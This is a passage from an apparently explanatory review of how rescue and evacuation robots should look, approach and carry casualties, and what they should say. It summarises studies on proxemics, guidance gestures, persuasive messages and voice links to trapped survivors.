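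The argument for animal-like robots is mostly that they comfort people. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* reports that people felt less pain when they touched PARO, a robot seal. That could help someone who has to wait hours for rescuers, though PARO could not travel far through rubble. Hashimoto and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who came across a four-legged robot had a better experience if a person was holding it on a leash. But a robot's resemblance to an animal can also make it seem threatening. One of the Delft volunteers thought that the crouching Spot looked like a dog stalking its prey and might pounce. None of this research shows that people are more likely to obey a robot because it resembles an animal.

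A plainly mechanical robot has the advantage that people expect less of it. An expressive one may encourage expectations that it can't meet.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people respond to Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and used the same words but stayed motionless with the rest. Its body was identical for both groups, so the experiment tested expressiveness rather than shape.

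Each man chatted with Pepper, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, while Pepper tried to change his mind. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, argued illogically and asked him to repeat himself. The researchers recorded how often he changed his decision to match Pepper's advice. They also gave him questionnaires, used a forehead sensor to measure activity at the front of his brain, and tested his saliva for oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding.

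Pepper's errors cut its influence on decisions by more than half. Accounts differ on whether expressiveness, such as nods and eye contact, made the damage worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in their own article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The paper's abstract is closer to the university's account, since it warns that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust.

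The hormone results are more tentative. During the expressive robot's errors, men with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that oxytocin was a sign of vigilance here rather than affection. This fits the PARO experiment, where oxytocin fell in people who had touched the seal, apparently because they relaxed. But the researchers used exploratory analyses to propose that brain activity influences oxytocin, which influences trust and then behaviour. Designers can act on the main result without relying on this explanation.

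Some of Pepper's errors would be hard to avoid in a real rescue. A robot in a noisy collapsed building will often have to ask people to repeat themselves, and may talk over someone whose voice is faint. If the robot has a friendly face, the person may think it is being rude rather than having trouble hearing.

### Size and markings

A robot's size has had some effect on how people behave towards it. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), a robotic service table on wheels approached 44 seated students who thought their experiment was over, carrying a tablet that invited them to answer 300 more questions. Similar numbers picked up the tablet, 17 of 22 with a 95-centimetre robot and 15 of 22 with a 132-centimetre one. But students answered about 133 questions on average for the short robot and 81 for the tall one (p = 0.05), and they were less comfortable with the tall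 one. They attributed their choices to curiosity, helpfulness or lack of time, and didn't mention the robot's height.

This is a borderline result from a small sample, and Baxter's height made no clear difference to the cadets. Faber and colleagues also cite an experiment with telepresence robots, which show a remote person on a screen. When the robot was shorter than the participant, the person operating it had less authority. So a short robot may be less frightening but a poor choice for an incident commander who needs to give orders through it.

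The largest effect of appearance on behaviour comes from branding. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small teleoperated robot outside locked Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, but 16 of 21 did when the robot had the logo of an invented food delivery company and carried a box of cookies. The branded robot also said it was making a delivery, so the difference can't be attributed to the logo alone. Branding changed little for groups, who usually let the robot in either way (10 of 14 without branding, 8 of 10 with it).

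A fire service's colours and badge could work in a similar way, and they fit on a tracked robot that has no room for a face. But these markings could backfire with people who are afraid of officials, who may hide from a robot that looks like a policeman. Markings also help only if people can see them and know what they mean.

Lights can make a robot easier to find in the dark, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. Booth and colleagues mention participants in a simulated emergency who said a lit sign reading "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" made the robot seem legitimate. The words may have mattered more than the light, and people don't always know the reasons for their own actions.

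### Two designs that could alarm a victim

Some new designs are much stranger than those in these experiments. The University of Queensland's *Paramedic cockroaches* (2026) describes giant burrowing cockroaches that researchers steer remotely through electrodes. Some carry cameras and others small medical injectors. Insects can crawl through narrow, debris-filled spaces, so the engineers don't have to build a machine that small. When a cockroach started within 15 centimetres of its target, 95 per cent of injections succeeded. The full task, reaching the target and injecting it, succeeded in 72 per cent of trials.

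Hai Nhan Le, one of the developers, accepts that many people might dislike the sight of a giant cockroach running towards them, but argues that it could save their lives. That may persuade someone who knows what the insect is for, but a person trapped in the dark would probably take it for an ordinary cockroach and brush it off or crush it. The reported success rates don't reflect this risk, because the test targets couldn't react. A voice from a second device, telling the person what was coming, might help more than any change to the insect's appearance.

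*Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a robot that the Californian company Satyress is developing for wildfires, disaster zones and toxic sites. It is more than six feet tall, with horns, four legs, a humanlike upper body and chainsaw attachments. The company advertises it as "more dangerous than it looks" and explains how to disable it, for instance by piercing its air reservoirs. Some people online suspect that it is an art project. Chainsaws are clearly useful in a burning forest, but horns don't help people who are waiting for rescue. The company says it can fit larger horns to stop the robot going through pedestrian doors.

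### Feelings and behaviour

Discomfort and refusal may be more closely connected in an emergency than in these experiments. Calm volunteers can dislike a robot and still walk past it or keep working, because they risk little and assume the researchers will keep them safe. Someone who is trapped or confused can't assume they are safe, and may pull away before thinking about what the robot is there to do. None of these experiments measured flinching, hiding or hitting out, the reactions that would matter most to a rescuer.

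For ordinary requests, though, designers have little reason, on this evidence, to pay for a humanlike body. People obeyed a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner about as long as they obeyed a humanoid, and giving a robot a logo and a plausible errand increased compliance more than any change of shape. A low posture and clear markings are cheap enough to be worth using even if they only make people feel safer.

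## How should a robot approach and carry someone who cannot get away?

A robot should approach an injured or trapped person smoothly, slow down over the last few metres, stay in view and warn them before touching them. Experiments in mock disasters support the advice about movement fairly well. The advice about warnings is based mostly on common sense, and there is very little evidence about how frightened people react when a robot takes hold of them.

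Most research on how close a robot should come involves people who can step back. The volunteers who met the four-legged robot Spot in a narrow corridor could still adjust their distance from it a little. Someone pinned under a beam can't, so the robot or its operator alone controls how close it gets and how fast. The operator also can't assume that a person who doesn't move away is calm, because they may be stuck.

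### The distances people keep

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from others and what those distances mean to them. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.46 metres from the body, the personal zone to about 1.2 metres and the social zone to about 3.7 metres, with the public zone beyond that. People usually let only those they are close to into the intimate zone, and keep strangers in the social zone or further away.

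People seem to apply similar rules to robots. In *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt had ten people rate a robot that passed them at various distances in a corridor. The participants were less comfortable when the robot entered their intimate zone. The sample was very small, but the result is hardly surprising.

A rescue robot has to come closer than a stranger normally would, because a camera needs a clear view of a wound, a sensor may have to touch skin, and a stretcher has to be beside the person it will carry. Bethel and Murphy (2007), in *Non-facial/non-verbal methods of affective expression*, note that a robot assessing a victim works within about three metres, on a path that takes it through the social, personal and intimate zones. They took the path from an earlier study in which medical staff examined victims remotely through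 a robot, and recorded the victim's view at seven points along it.

Staying further away can also cause problems. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who worked with Murphy on rescue robots, thought that a robot would seem insincere if it stopped 100 feet away and announced that it was very concerned about you (*Robots to the rescue*, Cimons, 2011). The victim might also not hear it in a noisy ruin.

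### Gentle movement in a mock disaster

Much of the advice on how rescue robots should move goes back to a large experiment by Cindy Bethel, Robin Murphy and their colleagues at the University of South Florida. The 128 participants were in the dark, in a realistic mock-up of a confined disaster site. *Non-facial and non-verbal affective expression in appearance-constrained robots* (Bethel, Bringes and Murphy, 2009) describes how two robots with no face or humanlike body followed the kind of path a robot would take in a medical assessment, in either a standard or an "emotive" mode.

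A robot without a face can still communicate through movement, posture, orientation, coloured light and sound. Robinette and Howard (2016), in *Incorporating a Model of Human Panic Behvior for Robotic-Based Emergency Evacuation*, summarise Bethel and Murphy's advice. The robot should speed up and brake smoothly, surround itself with blue light to convey calm, reassure the victim by voice and play music when it is not speaking. Robinette and Howard point out that robots typically move jerkily in unfamiliar surroundings, so making one move smoothly takes some engineering.

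The researchers combined participants' own ratings with physiological recordings, observations of their behaviour and structured interviews. This is a strength of the study, because a polite volunteer may say they felt fine while their pulse suggests otherwise. *Preliminary results* (Bethel, Salomon and Murphy, 2009) reported that people were calmer with the robots in emotive mode. But that mode combined several kinds of expression, so it is hard to know how much of the calming came from movement and how much from lights or sounds.

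Participants also judged the robots against the first one they had met. In a collapsed building, the first robot to reach someone is likely to be a search robot, which may have no role in treating or moving them. If it lurches towards them, that impression may affect how they respond to a gentler robot that arrives later with medical equipment. Search robot operators therefore have a reason to drive more gently once they have found someone, even if their own job is nearly over.

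Murphy thought the same movements would matter more to people who are really hurt. She told Cimons that volunteers who were rested, fed and inside for only an hour had reacted noticeably to the robots, and that someone already in pain or afraid would react more strongly. Over ten hours, she argued, a victim whom the robot scares or annoys might start to ignore its requests. That seems plausible for a long wait, but it may not hold for a quick rescue, where desperation can outweigh unease, as it may have when Antonina Horuzha climbed onto a machine she couldn't identify.

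### Slowing down over the last few metres

Murphy and Nass also wanted robots to move more slowly when they are close to a person. Henkel, Bethel and colleagues tested a version of this in *Evaluation of Proxemic Scaling Functions for Social Robotics* (2014), with 72 participants in another mock disaster. Their rescue robot measured its distance from the person and converted that distance into a "gain", a number that continuously adjusted its movements. A linear function changes the gain by the same amount for every step closer, while a logarithmic function changes it little at long range and quickly at short range.

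Participants reported more comfort and less stress when the robot used either function to adjust to distance than when it used neither. They preferred the logarithmic version on ratings of the robot's intelligence, likeability, submissiveness and awareness of personal space, so adjusting mostly at close range may also make the robot seem more considerate.

Another way to think about approach speed is the time left before contact, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A robot 2 metres away is 2.7 seconds from contact at 0.75 metres per second, and 6.7 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, used a version of this measure because it had tracked pedestrians' discomfort around electric scooters. People walking near the robot were more comfortable when its navigation method included the measure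 than when it didn't. The robot also moved more slowly with the measure, so some of the added comfort came from giving up speed.

If a rescue robot always stays three seconds from contact at its current speed, it must slow in proportion to its distance from the person, from 0.67 metres per second at 2 metres to 0.15 at the edge of the intimate zone. In theory it would never reach the person, but it would get from 2 metres to within 5 centimetres in about 11 seconds. A rescuer could usually take that long even in a fire.

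Driving slowly for the whole journey adds much more time. A robot carrying someone 100 metres needs about five and a half minutes at 0.3 metres per second, and a little over two at 0.75. Nass compared the right pace to that of emergency-room doctors, who move fast without running. For a carrying robot, that probably means a slow final approach and a faster, steady ride.

Smoothness may matter as much as speed. Jafari and colleagues also had people drive the robot by remote control, and walkers found this more comfortable than either autonomous method. Their ratings suggested that smoother movement was the reason. This is encouraging for teleoperated rescue robots, although a delayed video link and loose rubble will make smooth driving harder. The walkers could also step aside, which a casualty can't do.

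### Being carried

In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) simulated a medical evacuation at the University of Georgia with 61 participants, whose average age was 20. Thirty-one were "casualties", whom a wheeled robot collected and carried on a platform. The other 30 were bystanders, who stood between the pickup point and the ambulance exchange point. The route was 11 metres long.

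The robot drove itself at 0.3 metres per second in a slow mode and 0.75 in a fast one. In a third mode a hidden operator drove it at 0.5, using its camera and laser scanner. Everyone experienced each mode twice, in random order, and filled in a questionnaire after every trial.

| Average rating | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| General safety (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Relaxed (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 3.85 |
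| Comfortable (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Robot predictable (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.44 |
| Trust in its performance (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 3.20 |
| Robot consistent (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.18 |

Casualties felt less safe than bystanders, by about one standard deviation on the general question. The top of that scale was labelled "overly safe", so some people may have considered a middle score ideal. But casualties also felt less relaxed and comfortable, and trusted the robot less, so the difference is probably real.

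Both groups judged the same robot doing the same job, but a passenger feels jolts and corrections that a bystander does not. Relatives and rescuers who watch a robot carry someone away may therefore think the ride is more reassuring than it is. The operator may know even less about how the passenger is doing, like the young Ukrainian driver who worried for hours about whether her passenger was alive. Robot makers who want to improve the ride need to ask passengers.

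Pandey and colleagues don't report ratings for each of the three speeds, so the study can't show whether casualties would rather travel slowly or get the journey over with. A healthy student on an 11-metre ride also has little reason to hurry, unlike someone who is bleeding or under fire.

### A formula for feeling safe

Pandey and colleagues also tried to predict how safe a person feels from what the robot's sensors measure. Their safety index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

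index = clip([(d − (s(v)·v²/2A + Dmin)) / (Dmax − Dmin)]^ρ, 0, 1)

- d is the distance between the person and the robot.
- v is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and s(v) is its sign: plus 1 when they are getting closer, minus 1 when they are moving apart.
- A is the robot's maximum acceleration or braking, so v²/2A is the distance it needs to stop.
- Dmin is the smallest allowable distance, for example 0.46 metres, the edge of the intimate zone.
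- Dmax is a distance that counts as safe, for example 3.7 metres, where the public zone begins.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a positive number that represents how a particular person perceives safety.
- "Clip" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1.

If a robot is 2 metres from a person, approaches at 0.75 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is 0.75²/2, or about 0.28 metres. Adding Dmin gives 0.74 metres, which leaves 1.26 of the 2 metres. Dividing that by 3.24, the difference between Dmax and Dmin, gives an index of 0.39 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.29, the average for casualties, the index rises to 0.76, because raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it larger.

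After the experiment, the researchers chose the ρ for each person that brought the index closest to that person's safety ratings. They used ratings of the robot's approach while the person was in its view, not ratings of the ride. The average ρ was 0.97 for bystanders and lower for casualties. Pandey and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that casualties were more comfortable with a robot close by, probably because they expected it to come close.

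That is hard to reconcile with the ratings, in which casualties felt less safe. The mismatch is probably because the robot came right up to the casualties, which made the distance part of the formula small. Even a middling rating is then higher than the distance alone would predict, and only a low ρ can account for the difference. A low ρ may therefore mean that people accepted a closeness they had agreed to, without liking it. The average index was lower for casualties (0.85) than for bystanders (0.94), which fits the ratings better than the interpretation of ρ does.

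If engineers used ρ to control a robot, it could come closer to casualties, who reported feeling less safe and who in a real rescue couldn't move away. To keep the index at 0.76 while moving at 0.75 metres per second, the robot would have to stay 3.2 metres from a person whose ρ is 1, but could come within 2 metres of someone whose ρ is 0.29.

The ratings and the fitted index also conflict over repeated rides. Casualties' average safety ratings rose from 3.58 out of 5 in the first trial to 4.11 in the second, but their index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the index that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. The ratings are better evidence because people reported them directly. If the researchers used one ρ for each person across both trials, as their description suggests, the index could change between trials only because the recorded distances and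 speeds changed, regardless of how people felt. The study therefore gives some evidence that people get used to being carried, and no good reason to think that a second ride frightens them more.

The formula may also give too little weight to speed. When ρ is 1, slowing from 0.75 to 0.3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres raises the index only from 0.39 to 0.46, the same gain as backing off by about 24 centimetres, even though it more than doubles the time before contact. The formula leaves out jerky movement, the robot's direction of approach and whether the person can escape. Once the robot enters the intimate zone, the index is 0 for everybody, so a gentle lift scores the same as a rough one.

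Pandey and colleagues found that people fell into a few groups with similar index values, and suggest that robots could adapt to a person's type. However, some groups had only two or three members. A rescue robot cannot run six trials and a questionnaire with a stranger before helping them, so it needs a cautious default, which in this formula means a ρ of at least 1.

### Robots that get out of the way

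A casualty may also meet robots that have come for somebody else or are leaving the building. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, studied how such robots should behave. They had 56 people play a computer game in which they left a hotel room after a fire alarm and hurried along a corridor 2.2 metres wide, where they met four robots. For half the players, the corridor had small niches in the walls.

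Players liked the robots best when they pulled over to the wall or into a niche (average rank 1.29 out of 4, where 1 is best). Robots that kept moving along the edges of the corridor came next (2.25), followed by robots that froze (2.91) and robots that took the shortest path down the middle (3.55). The smallest gap between player and robot averaged 1.66 metres when the robots used niches and 0.81 metres without niches. In proxemic terms, using niches moved the robots from the player's personal zone to the social zone.

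When robots ignored the niches and moved along the walls, players felt more delayed than players in the corridor without niches. This effect was small (r = 0.15, p = 0.038), and the researchers found no difference in how the players moved. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect a robot that seems competent to use an obvious space, but they didn't measure expectations directly.

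The low ranking for freezing is more useful, because stopping is the usual fallback for a robot that meets a crowd. A stationary robot can feel like an obstacle to someone trying to leave, but a person who can't leave might welcome a pause because it gives them time to look at the robot. We can't tell from the game, because every player was on their feet and hurrying. In a real building, robots that aren't helping a casualty should probably wait in a side room or alcove to keep the corridor clear for the robot that is carrying someone.

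For safety, the game's robots also halved their speed when a person came within 5 metres and stopped completely within 1.5 metres. A stretcher robot that followed this rule would stop before it reached the person it was sent to collect. Engineers who adapt an ordinary delivery or hotel robot for rescue will have to replace such rules with ones that allow slower, gentler contact.

### Direction and warning

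Researchers know less about the best direction of approach than about speed. Jafari and colleagues mention earlier work in which pedestrians responded well to robots that moved in gentle curves, but a person lying in rubble may be reachable from only one side. Bethel and Murphy left open which movements a victim would find acceptable and how the surroundings affect the impression a robot makes. The most defensible advice is for the robot to stay in view if possible, since a person who can't turn their head may not notice a robot behind them until it touches them.

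Whether a victim can see the robot also depends on light. Murphy told Cimons that most rescue robots at the time were black with bright headlights, so in the dark they blinded people and could not be seen. She planned to dim the headlights and light the robot's body so that a victim could watch it approach. This is much cheaper than building a new body.

A spoken warning has a limited range. According to Robinette and Howard, Bethel and Murphy assumed that a robot would have to be in the personal or intimate zone to communicate with a victim. At that distance, the robot is already closer than most people would want a stranger to be. Any earlier warning therefore has to come from something visible, such as a soft light that approaches slowly, or from a person who has told the victim what to expect.

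None of these experiments tested whether advance notice calms people, but it is easy to give. The Ukrainian soldiers tried to give it to Horuzha by painting a message. An operator could also stop the robot about 1.2 metres away, say what it will do next and wait for an answer before moving it closer. This would take a few seconds, though there is no point in waiting for an answer if the person is unconscious.

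### Touch

The experiment with the robot seal PARO suggested that touching a robot can be pleasant. *Design and Evaluation of a Touch Centered Calming Interaction* explores whether touch alone can change how people feel when they are with an animal-like therapy robot. But in a therapy session, people can stroke a soft machine and stop whenever they like. A rescue robot may have to press a sensor against an injured arm or slide a platform under someone's back, and the comfort of stroking a seal is poor evidence of how that feels.

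The rescues in Ukraine don't show how people respond to being picked up by a robot, because Horuzha sat down on hers without help and soldiers lifted the disabled woman near Vovchansk onto hers. The casualties in Pandey and colleagues' short experiment were healthy volunteers. They rated their safety at several stages of each trial, but Pandey and colleagues don't report a separate figure for getting onto the robot.

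Until someone tests this, the cautious course is to let the person make contact first whenever they can move at all. The robot can stop beside them with its platform low and let them take hold of a rail or sit down. If they can't move, a human rescuer should lift them if one can reach them. Passengers could also have a simple way to ask the robot to pause, to restore some of the control they lost when they couldn't step away. But pausing on a road under drone attack could get them killed, so before they set off, the operator would have to tell them when the robot won't be able to stop.

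## What should a robot say and show, and who should be speaking?

What a robot should say depends mainly on whether the listener can leave. Someone who can walk out needs a direction and one short reason to follow it, because listening to more delays their escape. Someone trapped under rubble may need to hear a voice for hours, preferably a real rescuer's.

Expert advice on how much a robot should talk differs between evacuation, where talking loses time, and rescue, where a survivor can only wait. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner says that a robot should keep its exchanges with evacuees to a minimum and hold no question-and-answer sessions, partly because people may stop to marvel at it. Robin Murphy and Clifford Nass wanted a rescue robot to keep a survivor company throughout the wait.

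### Pointing the way

In a noisy building, a robot also needs to show people where to go. *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2014) compared six visual designs on the same simulated wheeled robot, which was 42 centimetres tall. Each of 192 online participants watched videos of one design, either near or far away, as it signalled four instructions: go left, go forward, turn around and stay put. After each video, they chose from a list the instruction they thought they had seen.

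| Design | Instructions understood |
|---|---|
| Robot alone, turning to face the way to go | 28.1% |
| Fixed sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" | 18.0% |
| One arm | 59.4% |
| Changing display on a tablet | 60.9% |
| Two arms | 71.1% |
| Two arms and a changing display | 75.8% |

The two best designs differ by only six answers out of 128, which could easily be chance (p = 0.396). Distance made a much clearer difference. Everyone understood the changing display up close, but from far away people got only about 22 per cent of its instructions right, and most didn't realise the robot had a screen. The researchers had deliberately chosen a distance at which nobody could read an 11-inch tablet, so this is evidence against small screens but not much evidence about large ones. Arms worked better at a distance, and a robot with two arms could cross them to make a recognisable "stop" gesture.

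The fixed sign did slightly worse than no sign, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.054). The sign partly hid the camera that viewers used to tell which way the robot was facing. A fire service that adds a badge to make a robot look official should check what the badge covers.

Confused viewers tended to guess that they should follow the robot. That would be a bad mistake if the robot was telling them to stay put while it fetched someone else.

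Two years later the same researchers built real versions of some of these robots. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, they showed films of the robots to 64 people online and live demonstrations to 48 others, nearly all students. The results were mostly within 8 percentage points of those for the virtual robots, which is useful for researchers who can't afford to build every design. The exception was the robot with two arms and no display. People understood 83 per cent of its instructions in the virtual version but only 56 per cent in person.

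About two-thirds of that gap came from "turn around", which only 2 of 16 people understood in person. Participants were standing against a wall and could see no way out behind them, so they decided that the robot must mean something else, and some thought it was beckoning. An evacuee in a real building could make the same mistake if they didn't know about a door behind them, although Robinette and colleagues dismiss the result as an accident of the room. The robot with both arms and a display avoided this problem, presumably because its screen spelled out "TURN AROUND". This is a better reason to combine arms with a display than the six extra answers in the first experiment.

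The display has to stay visible, though. When the combined robot turned to point left or forward, its tablet turned away from the viewer, and a few people lost track of the instruction. A screen on each side would fix this.

People also read meaning into features that nobody designed as signals. Some viewers who couldn't understand the robot took a green light on its base to mean "go", and others took a slight drift at the end of its path as a sign of which way to go. Viewers who could see the robot's arms move ignored the light. Designers should cover stray indicator lights, or at least choose colours that evacuees are unlikely to misread.

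Robots can also use lights to send deliberate messages. In *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication*, Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues (2022) used lights on an outdoor robot to express emotions that stood for events in a search, and found some evidence that this improved communication. However, their participants were playing rescue workers. A light that means "fear" might warn a crew of danger but also alarm the injured person lying next to the robot.

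All of these experiments measured understanding. Nobody had to leave a room, and viewers had little else to look at, so people in a real evacuation would probably understand less and might not act on what they understood.

### One sentence and a reason

A short, relevant reason seems to make people more willing to follow a robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in an online simulation of an office (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020). The robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles, to give them grounds for doubting it. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran to the left and the robot pointed to an exit on the right.

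| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

With the last message, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd, even though none of the messages included an apology for the detour. The 12 per cent figure comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation, so that comparison is a little less reliable than the others. But the last message was also clearly more effective than the bare invitation.

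Nayyar and colleagues were partly testing the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people will comply with a request that merely sounds as if it comes with a reason. About two more people out of 60 complied when the robot gave the empty reason "Because I am a robot" than when it gave only the invitation, which is no real support for the idea.

The most persuasive message was also misleading. It called one exit the closest when both were equally far away, and participants could not check. Whether a robot may deceive people to save them is an ethical question, but even designers who accept such deception should worry about a robot that mistakenly calls an exit the closest because its map is out of date.

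Every message was also a polite question. Wagner thinks an evacuation robot should act like an authority, but this experiment didn't test whether "Follow me, this exit is closest" would have worked better.

A second experiment, with 116 usable participants, compared the message about the closest exit with one of about 60 words. The long version added that an emergency had occurred elsewhere, that the robot had learned all the exits, and that it could use its camera to find an unblocked one. People who heard the long version were no more likely to follow the robot (39 per cent did, against 42 per cent for the short version), and they took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. That is a large delay, given that most groups in the first experiment took little more than 30 seconds.

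The delay is less certain than the paper's reported p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the test statistic it gives (t = 2.04, with 29 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Still, a 60-word message takes about 25 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace, compared with 5 or 6 for the short message. A robot that speaks at length in a corridor may also draw a crowd that blocks everyone else.

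### Tone and repetition

Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built a patrolling robot that adjusts its tone to the danger. One AI model describes what the camera sees, and a language model then rates the hazard from 0 to 10. The robot makes a calm inquiry at ratings up to 4, gives an alert at 5 to 7, and gives an urgent warning at 8 or more, sounding an alarm only from 5 upwards. It makes a calm remark if it sees a knife in a kitchen where someone is cooking, but if it sees the same knife in a public corridor, it sounds the alarm and messages the authorities.

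The robot scored 82 per cent for trust, 85 per cent for how well people understood it, and 78 per cent for preference over a version that reacted the same way to every knife, wherever the knife was. Oza and colleagues acknowledge that this version was easy to beat. More importantly, the participants only watched, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The scores suggest that bystanders found the warnings sensible, but they don't show that anyone would have moved out of the way.

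There is a little evidence that an urgent voice suits evacuation. In an online fire game, 30 players trusted an urgent voice more than a calm one and found it more appropriate. This makes sense because evacuees can respond to urgency by walking faster. But an urgent voice may only frighten someone pinned under a beam, so a rescue robot should probably sound calm even when its operators are in a hurry.

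A robot in a corridor will have to repeat itself, because new people keep arriving and a frightened person may miss the message the first time. But people stop heeding alarms that sound too often. Oza and colleagues account for this by setting their robot the goal of minimising the harm from hazards plus a penalty for excessive or repeated alerts. None of these experiments tested how much repetition helps. A reasonable default is to repeat the same few words to anyone who hasn't responded, and to change them only when the facts change.

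Wagner suggests a robot could also watch how someone reacts to an explanation and rephrase it accordingly. That makes sense for a person who refuses to leave a flat, but not for a stream of people already walking.

He also warns against giving directions only in English and recommends combining gestures, lights, signs and audio. Displays can easily switch languages, and arm gestures don't need one, although people can still misread them, as those against the wall showed.

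### Keeping a trapped person company

Rescuers may need four to ten hours to reach a survivor a robot has found deep in rubble, according to Microsoft's *Emergency Informatics and the Survivor Buddy Project*. During that time, the robot may be the person's only link to the outside world. Murphy and Nass began working on this problem in 2007 with the Survivor Buddy project.

*Survivor Buddy and SciGirls* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2010) describes a moving robot head with a touchscreen for a face. A trapped person could use it to hold video calls with rescuers or relatives, watch live television or listen to music. Two miners trapped in Australia had asked for music players with a Foo Fighters album while they waited.

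A mine collapse in Chile in 2010 trapped 33 men underground. CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* (2010), a post by Murphy's rescue robotics centre, explains that the centre's smallest suitable search robots needed a borehole about 9 inches wide, but the borehole in Chile was about 3.5 inches. The centre asked to observe, hoping to learn how trapped people react. A small speaker and microphone can fit down many holes that a robot head can't, so designers should make the voice link work without the rest of the robot.

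Several people may want to talk to a survivor through the same robot, typically a medic, a specialist in freeing trapped people, the leader of the search team and the robot's operator. Murphy and colleagues worried that the survivor would become confused or distrustful if the robot's manner changed with each speaker.

In *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues tested three ways for a robot to present itself. 84 students watched a news report about a deadly tornado, imagined that they were trapped, and met a simulated Survivor Buddy on their own computers. In one version, the robot was only a channel, and its voice introduced itself as the human controller. In another, the robot spoke for itself as a social being ("I am a robot that is here to help you"). The third mixed the two, with a robot that had its own identity but passed on messages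 from "my controller".

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Channel to a human | Mixture | Social being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 5.45 | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Isolation | 6.54 | 7.36 | 7.48 |

People were least afraid when the robot presented itself as a social being, and felt least alone when it presented itself as a channel. Groom and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the robot as a channel when rescuers and survivor have to coordinate closely, for instance if they fear a second collapse, and as a social being when the survivor may be going into shock.

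That advice goes further than the experiment supports. All three versions played recorded lines in the same synthetic voice, including the one in which the voice said it was a human controller. A real rescuer who could answer questions might reduce fear as well as loneliness. The students were also safe and could stop whenever they liked.

Half the students read and heard an explanation of the robot's role before they met it. They were more confident of rescue than the others (8.3 out of 10, against 7.4). To measure compliance, the researchers had the robot recommend one of two similar relaxation videos, six times. Students who had heard the explanation took its advice 3.57 times on average, and the others 3.12 times. Random choices would match the advice 3 times on average, so the advice had almost no effect without an explanation and a small effect with one. Choosing a video is also trivial,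 and people may respond differently when a robot asks them to keep pressure on a wound.

An explanation is still worth giving because it takes little effort. Nobody can brief a trapped person in advance, but Groom and colleagues suggest that the robot could start with a few lines about its role and the wider rescue.

A survivor mainly needs to know that somebody will answer, and may want to sleep or listen for digging, so the speaker needn't talk constantly. The speaker also has to be able to change style at once, because people who are waiting may suddenly have to leave, as happened at a rest station in the north tower of the World Trade Center in 2001. A companion that has chatted for hours should then give short instructions like any other guide.

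### Voice links on cheap search robots

Newer robots offer the voice link without the expressive head. SMURF is a small two-wheeled search robot that came out of CURSOR, a European and Japanese research project. SINTEF's *Robot to the rescue when buildings collapse* (2025) says each should cost around 50,000 Norwegian kroner, so that rescuers can afford to lose some. Drones can drop several onto a rubble pile, where the robots use cameras and a sensor that detects human scent to look for people. Allen (2025), writing in the EU magazine Horizon, reports field trials in Japan and Europe but describes SMURF as a prototype that isn't ready for deployment.

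SMURF has microphones and speakers, so the commander at the scene can talk to people it finds. SINTEF says the purpose is to find out how they are and decide whom to rescue first. That is a good use of the link, but a survivor who plays down their pain to seem brave could be rescued later as a result. The commander should ask specific questions, such as whether they can move their legs, and shouldn't assume that someone who doesn't answer is beyond help.

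Cheap robots can also find more people than rescuers have time to talk to. If ten SMURFs find ten people, one commander can't keep them all company. This is the best argument for letting a language model do some of the talking.

### A person, a recording or a language model

| | Remote person | Recorded message | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Short, if somebody is free | Almost none | Often several seconds |
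| If the link fails | Voice stops | Keeps playing from the robot | Stops, unless the model runs on the robot |
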